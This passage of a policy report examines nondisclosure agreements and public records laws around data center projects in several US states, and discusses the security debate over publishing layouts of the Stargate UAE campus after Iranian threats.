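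The Menomonie council approved a preliminary agreement with Balloonist in a closed session in March 2025. The local news site Eye on Dunn later found that the meeting documents published beforehand did not include the agreement's text. The city had added it in a revised version, which the site overlooked at the time. Researchers who download a council's documents before a meeting should therefore check for revisions afterward.

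### Counting NDAs in Wisconsin and Virginia

Wisconsin Watch found NDAs in four of the state's seven large data center projects, which were worth more than $57 billion in total.

| Community | Company | NDA | Public learned of project | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver Dam | Meta | December 2023 | February 2025 | Under construction |
| Menomonie | Balloonist | February 2024 | July 2025 | On hold |
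| Kenosha | Microsoft | May 2024 | November 2024 | Proposed |
| Janesville | Viridian | September 2025 | July 2025 | In negotiation |
| DeForest | QTS | None | October 2025 | Dropped |
| Port Washington | Vantage, with Oracle and OpenAI | None | Not given | Under construction |
| Mount Pleasant | Microsoft | None | Not given | Under construction |

The number of NDAs is an imperfect measure of secrecy. Janesville announced its project two months before signing anything. DeForest had no NDA, but its staff worked with QTS for at least seven months before telling the public. By March, Wisconsin Watch (2026) had reported NDAs in at least five communities. It also reported that a judge found Port Washington had not complied with the state's records law when it released e-mails about its data center without the attachments.

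Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent public records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center. University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of 31 localities had at least one nondisclosure agreement with a data center company.

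The 81% figure is the share of local governments with NDAs (25 of 31), but many reports get the unit wrong. Wisconsin Watch describes it as 25 of 31 projects, and Bisnow as 25 of 31 officials. A county with ten data centers and one NDA counts the same as a county with an NDA for every project, so the share of projects with NDAs could be well above or below 81%. The method is still sound and easy to copy, because a resident can ask the local government for any NDA it has signed.

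### Project Blue's user, power and water

On June 17, 2025, Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell 290 acres of county land to Beale for Project Blue. According to KGUN 9's *Pima Supes want less secrecy in business deals*, the company had insisted on secrecy about water and electricity. A month later AZ Luminaria named Amazon as the intended user, based on a 2023 county memo it had requested. County officials said they had released the memo by mistake.

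The developer, Beale, needed a second approval because it wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the campus could use city water. Annexation required a public process, and in July the city held information meetings and published a draft agreement. On its *Project Blue* website, the city acknowledged that NDAs had "constrained fact-sharing" and left a "communication void". Its fact sheet, also titled *Project Blue* (2025), gave the figures that residents had been missing.

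| | Main site, first phase | Main site, complete | Possible second site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 250–350 MW | 400–600 MW | 500–700 MW |
| Water per year | 440 acre-feet | 870 acre-feet | 1,040 acre-feet |

Once complete, the two sites would together need 900 to 1,300 MW and 1,910 acre-feet of water a year, or about 620 million gallons. The fact sheet correctly puts this at no more than 6% of the supply of reclaimed water, which is mostly treated wastewater and totals about 32,000 acre-feet. This did not reassure opponents in the desert city, which was in a long drought.

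On August 6 the city council voted unanimously to end the negotiations and the annexation. It also called for speeding up an ordinance on large water users and starting work on zoning rules for data centers (City of Tucson, *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue*, 2025).

Beale went ahead with the project outside the city. On August 25, Beale and Tucson Electric Power asked state regulators to approve a contract for 286 MW by 2028, according to AZ Luminaria (2025). That amount is within the fact sheet's range for the first phase. Beale also switched to air cooling, which uses more electricity. It said the campus's total power would stay the same, which would leave less for computing. If the switch raised the peak PUE from 1.2 to 1.4, for example, the IT power available from 286 MW would fall from 238 to 204 MW.

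The campus will now use far less water, drawn from wells on the site instead of the treated wastewater the city had planned to supply in the long term. Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site* reports an estimate of 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, not counting the water needed to fill the cooling system, and state permits for up to 96.5. Kunichoff (2026), in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*, reports that Beale expects to complete the first phase by the end of 2028. The fact sheet had said it could open as soon as 2027.

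The records don't show who will use the campus. Beale said in 2025 that it was the only company behind Project Blue, and Amazon said it had no commitment to the project. Both statements could be true if Amazon had lost interest or had not yet signed a lease. The memo and the NDA show that the county was expecting Amazon in 2023.

Hearings can also reveal a project's size without a leak. When Beale sought rezoning for a separate campus in Marana, northwest of Tucson, it applied through an unfamiliar company, Fremont Peak Properties LLC. KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*, which covered the final hearing, identified the company as Beale's and reported that each of the two sites would need 550 to 750 MW.

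### Pima County's 90-day rule

On September 2, 2025, Pima County's supervisors voted 4–1 to limit future NDAs. An NDA now initially lasts 180 days and can be extended to a maximum of two years, according to KGUN 9. The supervisors receive a confidential list of NDAs every quarter. The county must also publish a project's details, including the user and the likely effects on land, water and air, at least 90 days before a public body votes on it.

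If the new rule had applied to the Beaver Dam council's vote in July 2024, residents would have learned about the data center by April 2024, ten months earlier than they did.

Supervisor Steve Christy, who cast the only vote against the policy, called it a "farce" and said it might make companies think the county was closed for business. Heinz and the board's chair, Rex Scott, supported Project Blue and also voted for the limits. Heinz thought NDAs could cover early discussions but shouldn't continue through the approval process.

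*What is Project Gravel?* (Ferguson, 2026) uses county records to describe a plan for eight data center buildings on 160 acres near Sahuarita, south of Tucson. The county's procurement department had signed an NDA the previous year. The developer hopes to rely on a 1969 zoning decision, which would let county staff approve the buildings without a vote by the supervisors. The 90-day rule counts back from a vote, so it might never apply. The supervisors may still have to vote on an electrical substation for the site. Ferguson found no figures for water or energy in hundreds of pages of records.

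In September 2026 the supervisors extended the NDA policy to more kinds of development and asked companies with older agreements to follow it voluntarily. AZ Luminaria reports that they also widened a separate policy on environmental reviews. A project now gets a closer review if it expects to use about 7.5 million gallons of water a month (about 275 acre-feet a year) or needs a substation of at least 115 kilovolts. Project Blue's original design would have exceeded the water threshold, but the air-cooled version would not, so the substation test is probably more useful for new campuses.

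### What to keep secret, and until when

Developers' most concrete argument for secrecy is that it keeps land prices down. Neila Wilson, who manages data centers for Visa, said in Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret* that once a seller knows who the buyer is, "the price goes up exponentially". This argument no longer applies once the developer has bought the land or an option on it. It is also a poor reason to withhold information from a public landowner. Pima County was itself the seller, and the supervisors who had to approve the sale lacked information that might have affected the price.

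Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a developer also doesn't want competitors to know where it is going or how fast. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) notes that NDAs and shell companies can also help a developer get better subsidies or play one location off against another. A town that can't discuss an offer with its neighbors will find it hard to tell whether the developer is bluffing.

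Protecting trade secrets is the strongest reason for long-lasting confidentiality. Building designs and security controls can stay sensitive for as long as a site is running, and residents rarely need them to judge a proposal. Companies sometimes treat water use as a trade secret too. After Google bought 312 acres in Botetourt County, Virginia, the local water authority blacked out how much water the company's planned data center would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The Virginia Coalition for Open Government reports that the authority released the figures to a local news outlet, The Roanoke Rambler, after months of legal costs. Competitors may be able to infer something about a site's cooling from its water use, but that use also affects everyone who shares the supply.

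Many early plans fail, and Meta's Brad Davis said it wouldn't be fair to take a community through the "highs and lows" of choosing a site. Secrecy is reasonable while a company is comparing dozens of places. Once only a few remain, residents there might still prefer to hear about the plan early, even if it later fails.

Applied Digital, a listed company, is building a campus in Rapides Parish, Louisiana. Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, says in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* that NDAs protect officials from accidental insider trading, because a new campus can affect the share price. A public announcement would also solve that problem, but the state didn't announce the deal until May 2026, after the local board had approved it in April at a public meeting with little discussion.

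Local governments mostly sign NDAs because they fear losing the project. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, said that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". She also argued that they let companies share more with officials. But West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, attracted a $10 billion data center without any NDAs. It posted the signed deal online, along with the agreements on water, power and land. This one case doesn't prove that governments can refuse NDAs without losing projects, since a developer that chooses another town may leave no record of why.

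Critics object most to secrecy that lasts until a decision is final. In *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Noël argues that developers often hide details until they have their permits and subsidies. Bonds argues that officials need to know a company's name so they can check how it has behaved elsewhere.

The two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree largely about whether to disclose a project during the months of staff work before it reaches elected officials. Braun accepts that the public should know once a proposal is ready for those officials to consider, after staff have checked the zoning and utilities. Prescott Balch, a retired technology executive who advises residents in Wisconsin, wants disclosure as soon as local leaders start to consider a project. Details of power, water and tax breaks should be public well before a vote,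 because they are much of what officials are voting on. The company's name can stay private until the company has secured the land, but there is little reason to withhold it after that.

### Microsoft's change of policy

On March 18, 2026, Microsoft announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments and end its existing ones worldwide. In *Putting communities first*, Microsoft says it had used them to protect commercial information and for early security reasons, but now considers openness with communities "paramount". It will still ask governments to withhold trade secrets, such as the detailed designs and security controls in a building permit application. It also says it may not have every detail at the start because it buys land before it designs the buildings.

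The promise doesn't cover NDAs with landowners or private developers, and Microsoft could reverse it at any time. Blaine Halverson, an opponent of the Menomonie project, pointed out that a company can give up NDAs and still be secretive. Bisnow reports that Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise when they appeared at a later hearing in Ohio. Beale told The Frontier that NDAs "can inhibit the kind of communication we want to have with communities".

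Some evidence suggests that secrecy can delay or kill a project. The Arizona Daily Star reports that secrecy contributed to Tucson's vote against Project Blue. QTS's plan in DeForest collapsed the day after Wisconsin Watch revealed months of private talks, though a state agency had also criticized the annexation the plan needed. David Tolson, chief executive of the developer DBT Data, says his company won support simply by sharing its plans in a place that had rejected five earlier projects. He has an interest in saying so, and Bisnow, which reported his claim, doesn't name the place.

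Beaver Dam's project, however, was secret for over a year and is now under construction. Microsoft signed no NDA in Caledonia, Wisconsin, but still withdrew because residents opposed its project.

In Marana, Beale applied in October 2025, held a neighborhood meeting in November and had its rezoning by January, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*. Beale's other Arizona project, Project Blue, took from 2023 to December 2025 just to close the land sale. Openness may have helped in Marana, but the town had also adopted rules for data centers a year earlier, and the application date doesn't show how long Beale had already been talking to officials.

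## Florida, Delaware and Pennsylvania: rewriting the rules on disclosure

Pima County's agreement with Amazon let the county release whatever the law required, so what residents could learn depended partly on Arizona's public records act. Every state has such an act. In 2026 many legislatures considered changing what the public can see of a data center plan, or what officials may promise a developer, but few proposals became law.

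### Records acts and their exemptions

Under a records act, a document that a government holds is usually public unless a specific exemption covers it. Florida's rules are unusually strict. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), written by committee staff, anyone may inspect or copy material that a state or local agency made or received in connection with official business. A site plan that a developer e-mails to a city planner is therefore a public record when it arrives. Only the legislature can create an exemption, by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. It must explain why the secrecy is necessary and make the exemption no broader than that purpose requires.

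Data center developers mostly rely on exemptions from disclosure for trade secrets, economic development and security. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't know it, such as an unusual cooling design. Economic development exemptions cover a company's plans while it is choosing a site, and security exemptions cover things like alarm systems and network diagrams. The wording of the exemptions varies, so a campus's water use might be public in one state and a trade secret in another.

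Florida also distinguishes "exempt" records from "confidential and exempt" records. Officials may sometimes choose to release an exempt record, but they can release a confidential and exempt one only when a statute allows it. A developer whose plans are only exempt depends on officials' discretion, which is one reason to want an NDA as well.

The agency that holds a record first decides whether to release it, and the route for appealing a refusal depends on the state. In Pennsylvania, the requester can appeal to the Office of Open Records, a state agency, before going to court. In Florida, the requester can sue. For some exemptions, *Chapter 2026-120* (Florida Legislature, 2026) requires the judge to read the disputed record in private. If the exemption doesn't apply, the judge must order the agency to produce the record immediately.

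In Oregon, district attorneys hear appeals about local records. When the city of The Dalles refused to tell The Oregonian how much water Google's data centers used, the district attorney ordered it to release the figures. The city then sued the newspaper, with Google paying its legal costs, and gave up more than a year later. AI Now Institute's *Amend State Transparency Laws to Ensure Public Disclosure* cites the case as an example of bad-faith litigation, though it wrongly names Google as the plaintiff. Residents may have to vote on a project, or watch others vote, long before a dispute like this ends.

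An NDA can't override a records act. If only the legislature can create an exemption, a city can't create one by signing a contract. Huangpu reports in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* that Larry Padora, who chairs the Schuylkill County commissioners in Pennsylvania, signed an NDA after the county's lawyer told him and the company that the state's Right-to-Know Law would apply anyway. The NDA's main effect is on what officials volunteer. Padora didn't disclose that the planned user was Amazon until after the announcement. He had learned the name at a meeting, and a records request can't obtain something an official has only heard.

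### Protected information about the grid

Federal law protects some information about the power grid as Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, uses this category for engineering or design details that could help someone plan an attack, such as a substation's detailed wiring diagram or a computer model of how power flows through a region. The definition excludes information that simply gives the general location of infrastructure.

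FERC or the Department of Energy decides what qualifies. A designation lasts up to five years and can be renewed. During that time, federal law bars state and local governments from releasing the designated electric information under their own records acts, so this exemption is harder to overcome than an ordinary state one. A requester can challenge a designation in federal court. Someone with a legitimate need, such as an engineer working for an opponent in a utility case, may get access without going to court by signing an NDA with FERC.

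A developer can't get this protection by stamping "CEII" on a site plan. The total megawatts a developer requests for a campus isn't an engineering detail, and neither is the outline of a substation visible in satellite images. Documents that mix protected and unprotected information are harder to handle. An interconnection study, for example, may have the requested megawatts on one page and a wiring diagram on the next. Residents can still learn the demand if the agency blacks out the diagram instead of withholding the whole study.

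### What Florida enacted

Florida's SB 484 doesn't limit nondisclosure agreements. Its final text, Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), doesn't mention them. Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* correctly reports that the law contains no ban, but FSU College of Law's *Public Records and Data Center Development* describes it as restricting agencies from signing such agreements.

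The confusion probably comes from an earlier Florida Senate committee draft, which barred agencies from signing NDAs about potential data centers and voided any such agreement. The Senate was willing to pass the strong transparency rules that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted, but the House was not. Route Fifty, citing Florida Politics, reports that the House rewrote the bill after its members talked with the White House. The rewritten bill passed the Senate 31–6 and the House 92–16, and took effect on July 1, 2026, according to FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework*.

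The law does shorten the time that data center developers can keep their plans confidential. Florida lets a company ask an economic development agency, in writing, to keep its plans confidential for 12 months. Other businesses can get up to 12 months more if they are still considering the state, but data centers no longer can. If a data center developer makes the request on March 1, 2027, confidentiality now ends by March 1, 2028, instead of possibly lasting until March 2029. If the state signs an incentive deal in the meantime, the plans may become public sooner.

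A year is still long enough for a project to get most of its approvals. Beaver Dam's council approved its preliminary agreement with Meta's shell company about seven months after the NDA. When the exemption ends, the agency doesn't have to publish anything, so a resident still has to know there is something to request. *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a survey by the North Dakota Legislative Council for that state's lawmakers, overstates the change when it says Florida requires disclosure of data center agreements after 12 months.

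SB 484's water rules may make more information public than its records provision does. They apply to a "large-scale data center", defined as a site with an expected peak load of at least 50 MW. Such a site can't get a water permit without a hearing. An application for an average of at least 100,000 gallons a day, or about 112 acre-feet a year, must list every source and amount of water for cooling, employees and landscaping.

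The first phase of Project Blue's original design would have exceeded this threshold by itself, so in Florida the developer would have had to provide the full list. The air-cooled version would fall below the threshold but would still need a hearing if the developer applied for a water permit. A campus that buys water from a city might not need its own permit.

The law also forbids utilities from knowingly serving a large customer controlled by a "foreign country of concern". Anyone entitled to vote at least 25% of a company's shares is presumed to control it. A utility will therefore have to find out who controls a shell company, but the law doesn't require it to tell the public what it finds.

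### SB 1118 and the security exemption

A second Florida bill, SB 1118, would have restored by statute a limited amount of the secrecy that developers could no longer have secured by contract under the original SB 484. The exemption needed its own bill because Florida's constitution doesn't allow a bill that creates a records exemption to contain other substantive provisions.

Under SB 1118, a developer could have asked a county or city to keep its plans confidential for 12 months, if it asked before filing a formal application. The local government would still have had to disclose that the project was a data center, a requirement that would have made a big difference in Beaver Dam. Officials could also have shared the plans with any agency that had to regulate the project.

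The bill's other exemption was worse for residents. It covered "confidential business information" for as long as the company kept it private. This included business plans, security measures, audit reports and anything about "competitive interests" whose release would harm the company's business. A developer could have argued that its power and water use fell into that last group.

SB 1118 cleared its third committee by 16 votes to 8, exactly the two-thirds it would have needed on the floor. It died without a floor vote on March 13, 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 1118* (2026). Florida therefore has neither the bill's NDA ban nor its requirement to disclose that a secret project is a data center.

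Chapter 2026-120, another law from the same session, may matter more over time. It revises an exemption for cybersecurity records and keeps "information relating to critical infrastructure" confidential. It defines critical infrastructure as existing or proposed information technology and operational technology whose loss would harm security, the economy, public health or public safety. Operational technology means the hardware and software that control physical equipment, such as pumps and cooling systems.

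It is unclear whether this covers a private AI campus. The section is titled "Agency cybersecurity information", and most of its other items concern the government's own systems, so a court could reasonably read it narrowly. But the definition isn't limited to systems that an agency owns. A developer could argue that a building full of servers is proposed information technology, and that losing it would hurt the economy. The law protects network diagrams only if disclosing them could help an intruder. The critical infrastructure item has no such condition, so a broad reading could cover a campus's power demand as well as its door locks.

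The act also closes any part of a public meeting that would reveal protected information, though officials must record that part. It requires a judge to read certain disputed records in private, but not those about critical infrastructure. The exemption expires in October 2031 unless the legislature renews it.

### Delaware's ban

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) is much simpler. It prohibits state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that would keep the public from getting information about a large data center, defined as one that uses or can use at least 100 MW. The television station WBOC reports that, under the bill as introduced, an NDA that broke this rule would be "void and unenforceable". That would protect an official who decided to talk, because the developer couldn't sue for breach of contract.

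The Senate passed SB 312, the NDA ban, 20–0 on June 11, 2026, and the House passed it 37–3 on June 24, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). In July the bill was waiting for Governor Matt Meyer's signature, which remains unconfirmed. CoastTV's *Gov. Matt Meyer enacts sweeping data center cost and energy laws* lists the four bills in the package he approved in August, and SB 312 isn't one of them.

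Delaware's ban, if it is in force, has some gaps. Amazon's buildings in Pecos County, Texas, are about 75 MW each, so the ban would cover a similar campus only if Delaware counts all the buildings together. Florida avoids this problem by counting the combined load of all companies at a "single location". Delaware's bill also names only state agencies, counties and municipalities, so it may not cover a nonprofit like the one that signed Beaver Dam's NDA.

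SB 312 also leaves existing records exemptions in place. It stops officials from promising secrecy, but Delaware's records act still determines which documents they have to release.

### Pennsylvania's officials and its tax exemption

Spotlight PA, a nonprofit news outlet, used public records requests to find at least eight NDAs that Pennsylvania officials had signed for data center projects. The signers included township supervisors, county commissioners and Rick Siger, a member of the governor's cabinet. Siger's agreement with Amazon covers anything marked confidential and anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential", so he has to guess which unmarked information is covered.

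Other officials refused to sign. Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, turned down an NDA that the power company Talen Energy wanted before it would meet him. The meeting never took place, so although High was free to speak, he didn't find out until months later that the project was a data center. A ban on these NDAs could help, since a developer that needed local support would have to meet officials without one or not at all. High, however, is wary of state involvement and would rather let local voters decide.

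Governor Josh Shapiro's executive order of August 2026 can't solve this problem statewide, because orders of this kind bind only agencies under the governor's authority. It could restrict a cabinet secretary such as Siger, but counties and townships, which make most zoning decisions, can still sign NDAs. A later governor could also revoke the order.

Two bills would go further. State senator Tracy Pennycuick proposes to ban public agencies from signing NDAs with data center developers. State representative Joe Ciresi's bill would limit a sales tax exemption to data centers that pledge not to use NDAs. The House passed Ciresi's bill 171–31, and by late summer it was waiting in the Senate Finance Committee.

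The tax exemption gives developers a strong reason to accept Ciresi's approach. At Epoch AI's standard cost, 100 MW of IT power requires about $2.6 billion of servers and networking equipment. Pennsylvania's 6% sales tax on that would be $156 million, and most campuses would owe sales tax again when they replace their servers every few years. Few developers would give up that much money to keep an NDA, but a developer that didn't want the exemption could still demand secrecy.

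Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, called a complete ban on NDAs a "slippery slope" and suggested limiting how long they last or which topics they cover. That is close to what SB 1118 tried to do in Florida, and to Pima County's 90-day rule.

### North Dakota's argument over penalties

A ban also needs a penalty. Ohio and Michigan considered fines of up to $1,000, which is trivial beside a campus that costs billions. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Proposed Amendments to Senate Bill No. 2406* (2026), an agency that signed a forbidden NDA would also pay up to $1,000 for each violation, but the developer could lose the whole project.

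Under the bill, no agency could grant a permit, rezoning or tax incentive to a developer that had signed an illegal NDA for the project. Developers would also have to declare under penalty of perjury that they hadn't signed one, and an agency could revoke a permit it had already issued if a developer violated that requirement. The NDA ban would apply to other industrial projects as well as data centers. It would also cover contractors and anyone else acting for the government, so an economic development nonprofit couldn't sign an NDA on a city's behalf.

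At a hearing on September 1, 2026, Governor Kelly Armstrong said the bill wasn't needed because North Dakota's records laws already prevent such agreements. Senator Tim Mathern, who introduced it, replied that breaking those laws has very little consequence. A supporter from the North Dakota Catholic Conference likewise told lawmakers the bill "has teeth" (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*).

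Armstrong and several business groups objected to punishing a company because an official broke the law. Such a punishment is less unfair than it sounds, since the company also has to sign the NDA and usually writes it. Terry Effertz, who leads the industry group TechND, made a better argument. If a forbidden NDA came to light after construction had begun, revoking the permit could put people out of work over what Effertz called "a paperwork violation". A state could avoid this by blocking new permits and tax breaks while leaving existing permits alone, or by fining the company a percentage of the project's cost.

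Armstrong also supported an amendment that allows NDAs for information that is already confidential or exempt under state law. His example was the state-owned Bank of North Dakota, which sees companies' private finances when they apply for loans. The exception makes sense for loan files, but it could weaken the ban. If a state's records act exempts a developer's plans during site selection, as Florida's does, officials could still sign an NDA covering those plans.

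An Applied Digital campus near Harwood prompted some of the debate. Mathern said residents learned of it only six weeks before the company planned to break ground. Nick Phillips, an Applied Digital executive, said its NDA had lasted about six weeks and ended when the company began applying for permits. Both accounts may be accurate. If permits take only a few weeks, ending secrecy at the application stage gives residents little time, so a minimum notice period before the vote would help them more.

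Lawmakers were due to take up the bill in a special session the next day. Even if they passed it in this form, it would last only until June 30, 2027.

### How many states have acted

By September 2026, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced bills to restrict NDAs for data centers. The North Dakota survey lists 13 of these states: Delaware, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota and Wisconsin. The other two are North Dakota, whose bill came after the survey, and Utah, where the bill is the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026). The total is 17 if it includes New York and Indiana, where AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs) in Economic Development* reports broader bills covering economic development projects in general.

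By August 21, only Delaware's bill had passed a legislature, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). At the start of September, no statewide ban had yet been confirmed. There would be one if Meyer signed Delaware's bill, and two if North Dakota also enacted SB 2406 in its special session. Business opposition is one reason there are so few, and Florida's experience suggests that even a ban the governor supports can be dropped in the final negotiations.

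Some states have required disclosure without banning NDAs. Oklahoma's new ratepayer law requires electricity customers of 75 MW or more to notify the utility commission, the county commissioners and their neighbors within 60 days of buying land. The notice comes too late to push up the price of the land. It may not reveal much, though, if the buyer is a shell company and the notice doesn't have to name the eventual user.

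### AI Now's proposals and one site plan

AI Now wants states to specify what a developer can't call a trade secret. Its list includes projected and actual energy and water use, emissions from on-site generation, the value of any tax abatement, and the names of every company involved, from the financiers to the end user. Developers would also have to give officials digital copies of their documents, so they couldn't show a plan on a video call without leaving a copy that the public could request.

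To compare the proposals, suppose a developer gives a county's economic development office a site plan for a 300 MW campus in January, with a summary of the project's power and water use and its tax savings, and asks in writing for confidentiality. In July, the developer files the same documents with a zoning application. The table shows when a resident could expect to get each item under each rule, assuming no leak or hearing reveals it earlier.

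| Item | Florida's enacted SB 484 | Florida's failed SB 1118 | Delaware's SB 312 | AI Now's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That it is a data center | July | January | January | July |
| The end user's name | July, if the application gives it | The next January | January, unless exempt | July |
| Building outlines | July | The next January | January, unless exempt | Depends on existing law |
| Power and water use | July, unless a trade secret | The next January, or never | January, unless exempt | July |
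| Tax savings | The next January at the latest | The next January, or never | January, unless exempt | July |
| Substation wiring diagram | Withheld if protected | Withheld if protected | Withheld if protected | Withheld if federally protected |
| Camera positions | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld if exempt | Unclear |

The July dates for Florida assume that the confidentiality request applies only to the economic development office, not to the zoning department's copy. SB 1118 would have covered the whole county, so residents would have learned sooner that a data center was coming but later who would use it. The Delaware column depends heavily on the phrase "unless exempt", because voiding an NDA lets officials talk but doesn't require them to release anything. In North Dakota, the amended bill would allow an NDA for exactly the exempt items.

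AI Now's proposal would do the most to settle disputes over power, water and tax figures, because an official could check a list instead of deciding whether each number is valuable to competitors. One weakness is that it covers information a government collects "during the application process", so it wouldn't clearly cover the six months of talks before July. Delaware's ban applies to that period, and a state could adopt both.

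Second, the wording is too broad in places. AI Now says that information from the application process isn't sensitive, then lists what this "includes". Read literally, that could make the camera positions public along with the water use. A legislature could fix this by making the list complete and adding an exception for security plans. The requirement to name the end user also can't help when there isn't one yet. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, a developer's lawyer told supervisors that several companies were interested in a proposed data center and that one would become a partner after the zoning was approved. At that stage, a disclosure law could at most have made the developer name those companies or admit that none had signed.

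## Stargate UAE: satellite images in a military threat

Legislators exempt wiring diagrams and alarm systems from disclosure because an attacker might use them. That risk became much more concrete for AI campuses in 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March and then, in April, broadcast satellite images of OpenAI's unfinished campus in Abu Dhabi with a threat to destroy it.

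### The strikes on Amazon and the April video

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28. On March 1, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that the drone strikes disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf for more than 24 hours. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain were damaged, and that Amazon's cloud services in the region had still not fully recovered in September.

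Some early rumors exaggerated the damage. SynMax (2026) checked its own images and found a clear change to the roof of one Amazon building in the UAE, but nothing to support claims that a site had been "scorched to the ground". However, an image of a roof shows little about the condition of the servers beneath it, and six months of disruption suggest serious damage somewhere.

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, then named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets". According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), the list included Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, the Emirati company that leads the Abu Dhabi project. Stargate UAE is the first phase of that project, a 1 GW cluster on a campus planned for 5 GW.

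In a video released on April 3, Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would retaliate against energy and technology infrastructure in the region, including that of companies with American shareholders. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) reports that the video then zoomed in on Abu Dhabi in Google Maps and stopped at an apparently empty patch of desert. A caption read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The same patch then appeared in what looked like night vision, with the campus clearly visible.

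### Had Google hidden the campus?

Google's image may show empty desert because it was taken before construction began. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to June 9, 2025, so any earlier image would show bare ground, and Google's free images are often many months old. Deliberate censorship usually looks different, since Google Maps often blurs sensitive military sites, as the Space.com article *'It probably will start a precedent'* points out. The image's date would probably settle the question, but the press accounts don't give it, and none offers evidence that Google removed anything.

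The project was public knowledge. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (October 2025) carried a construction photograph from the Emirati state news agency. A photo caption in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) mentions a model of the cluster on display at Adipec, an energy trade show in Abu Dhabi. The sharp satellite image that Epoch AI uses shows two partly built data centers by November 16, 2025.

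It is less clear whether Iran could have looked up the exact location in public sources in April. Two people told Reuters that the video had shown the right place, near an air base that hosts American troops. In September, Reuters described the location as not publicly known, which may mean only that no official had announced it. By November, anyone could see the site on Epoch AI's page, and the commercial directory Data Center Map also lists both buildings. But Epoch AI's database contained only American campuses when it launched, so the researchers must have added this one later, and the date of their image doesn't show when they published it.

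The press accounts don't identify who took the images in the video, but almost any recognizable picture would have worked for the threat, including the one the Emirati government had released.

### Construction since the threat

None of the later reports describes a strike on the campus. In October an executive at a state-owned AI company said work there had "never stopped", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The article describes the first 200 MW as almost finished.

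Epoch AI expected those 200 MW to start operating on December 1, 2026. The forecast is weak because the newest image in the entry was a year old when Epoch AI last updated the entry in November. It also relies on a comparison with Khazna's other site, the delayed building in Ajman, which looked three to six months further along in November 2025 and was due only in December 2026.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for the rest of the campus because of the war. The first phase would continue at the same site with extra protection, but the remaining capacity would probably be spread across several places around the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground buildings. G42 said work was "progressing as planned" but added that the project's details were under continuous review for security, which doesn't rule out the changes Reuters' sources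 described.

### The case for withholding a layout

Turning a satellite image into a useful plan takes work, and anyone who downloads Epoch AI's results can skip most of it. Epoch AI's public viewer for Stargate UAE labels the buildings separately from the power and cooling equipment around them. A military with skilled analysts could produce the same map, but it has many sites to study, and the hours saved could matter in a war.

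Records that are harmless alone can also become harmful when someone combines them. A hearing notice gives a campus's address, an investor disclosure names the tenant, and a utility case describes the power supply. With all three, an attacker can work out which of many similar buildings is worth attacking. In the Southaven case, the Justice Department argued that the military relies on xAI's model, which gave hostile readers a reason to care about photographs that otherwise concerned air pollution. Cleanview's discovery of Amazon at GW Ranch shows how quickly a few researchers can connect separate files, and AI tools make the searching easier.

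This is a weakness in any system where officials judge one record at a time, because a clerk releasing a site plan can't know what three other agencies have already published. But the argument can justify almost any refusal, since any record might be the missing piece. A company that relies on it should have to explain, to a judge in private if necessary, which combination of records it fears and show that the others are already available.

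The argument that publication is permanent applies especially well to buildings. An image of aircraft or troops loses most of its military value within days because they move, while a data center stays in place for decades. The Emirati news agency released its construction photograph four months before the war, when publicity probably seemed harmless, and could not withdraw it in March. Someone deciding whether to publish a detailed layout has to consider who might want it in ten years.

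### What Iran could find out without public records

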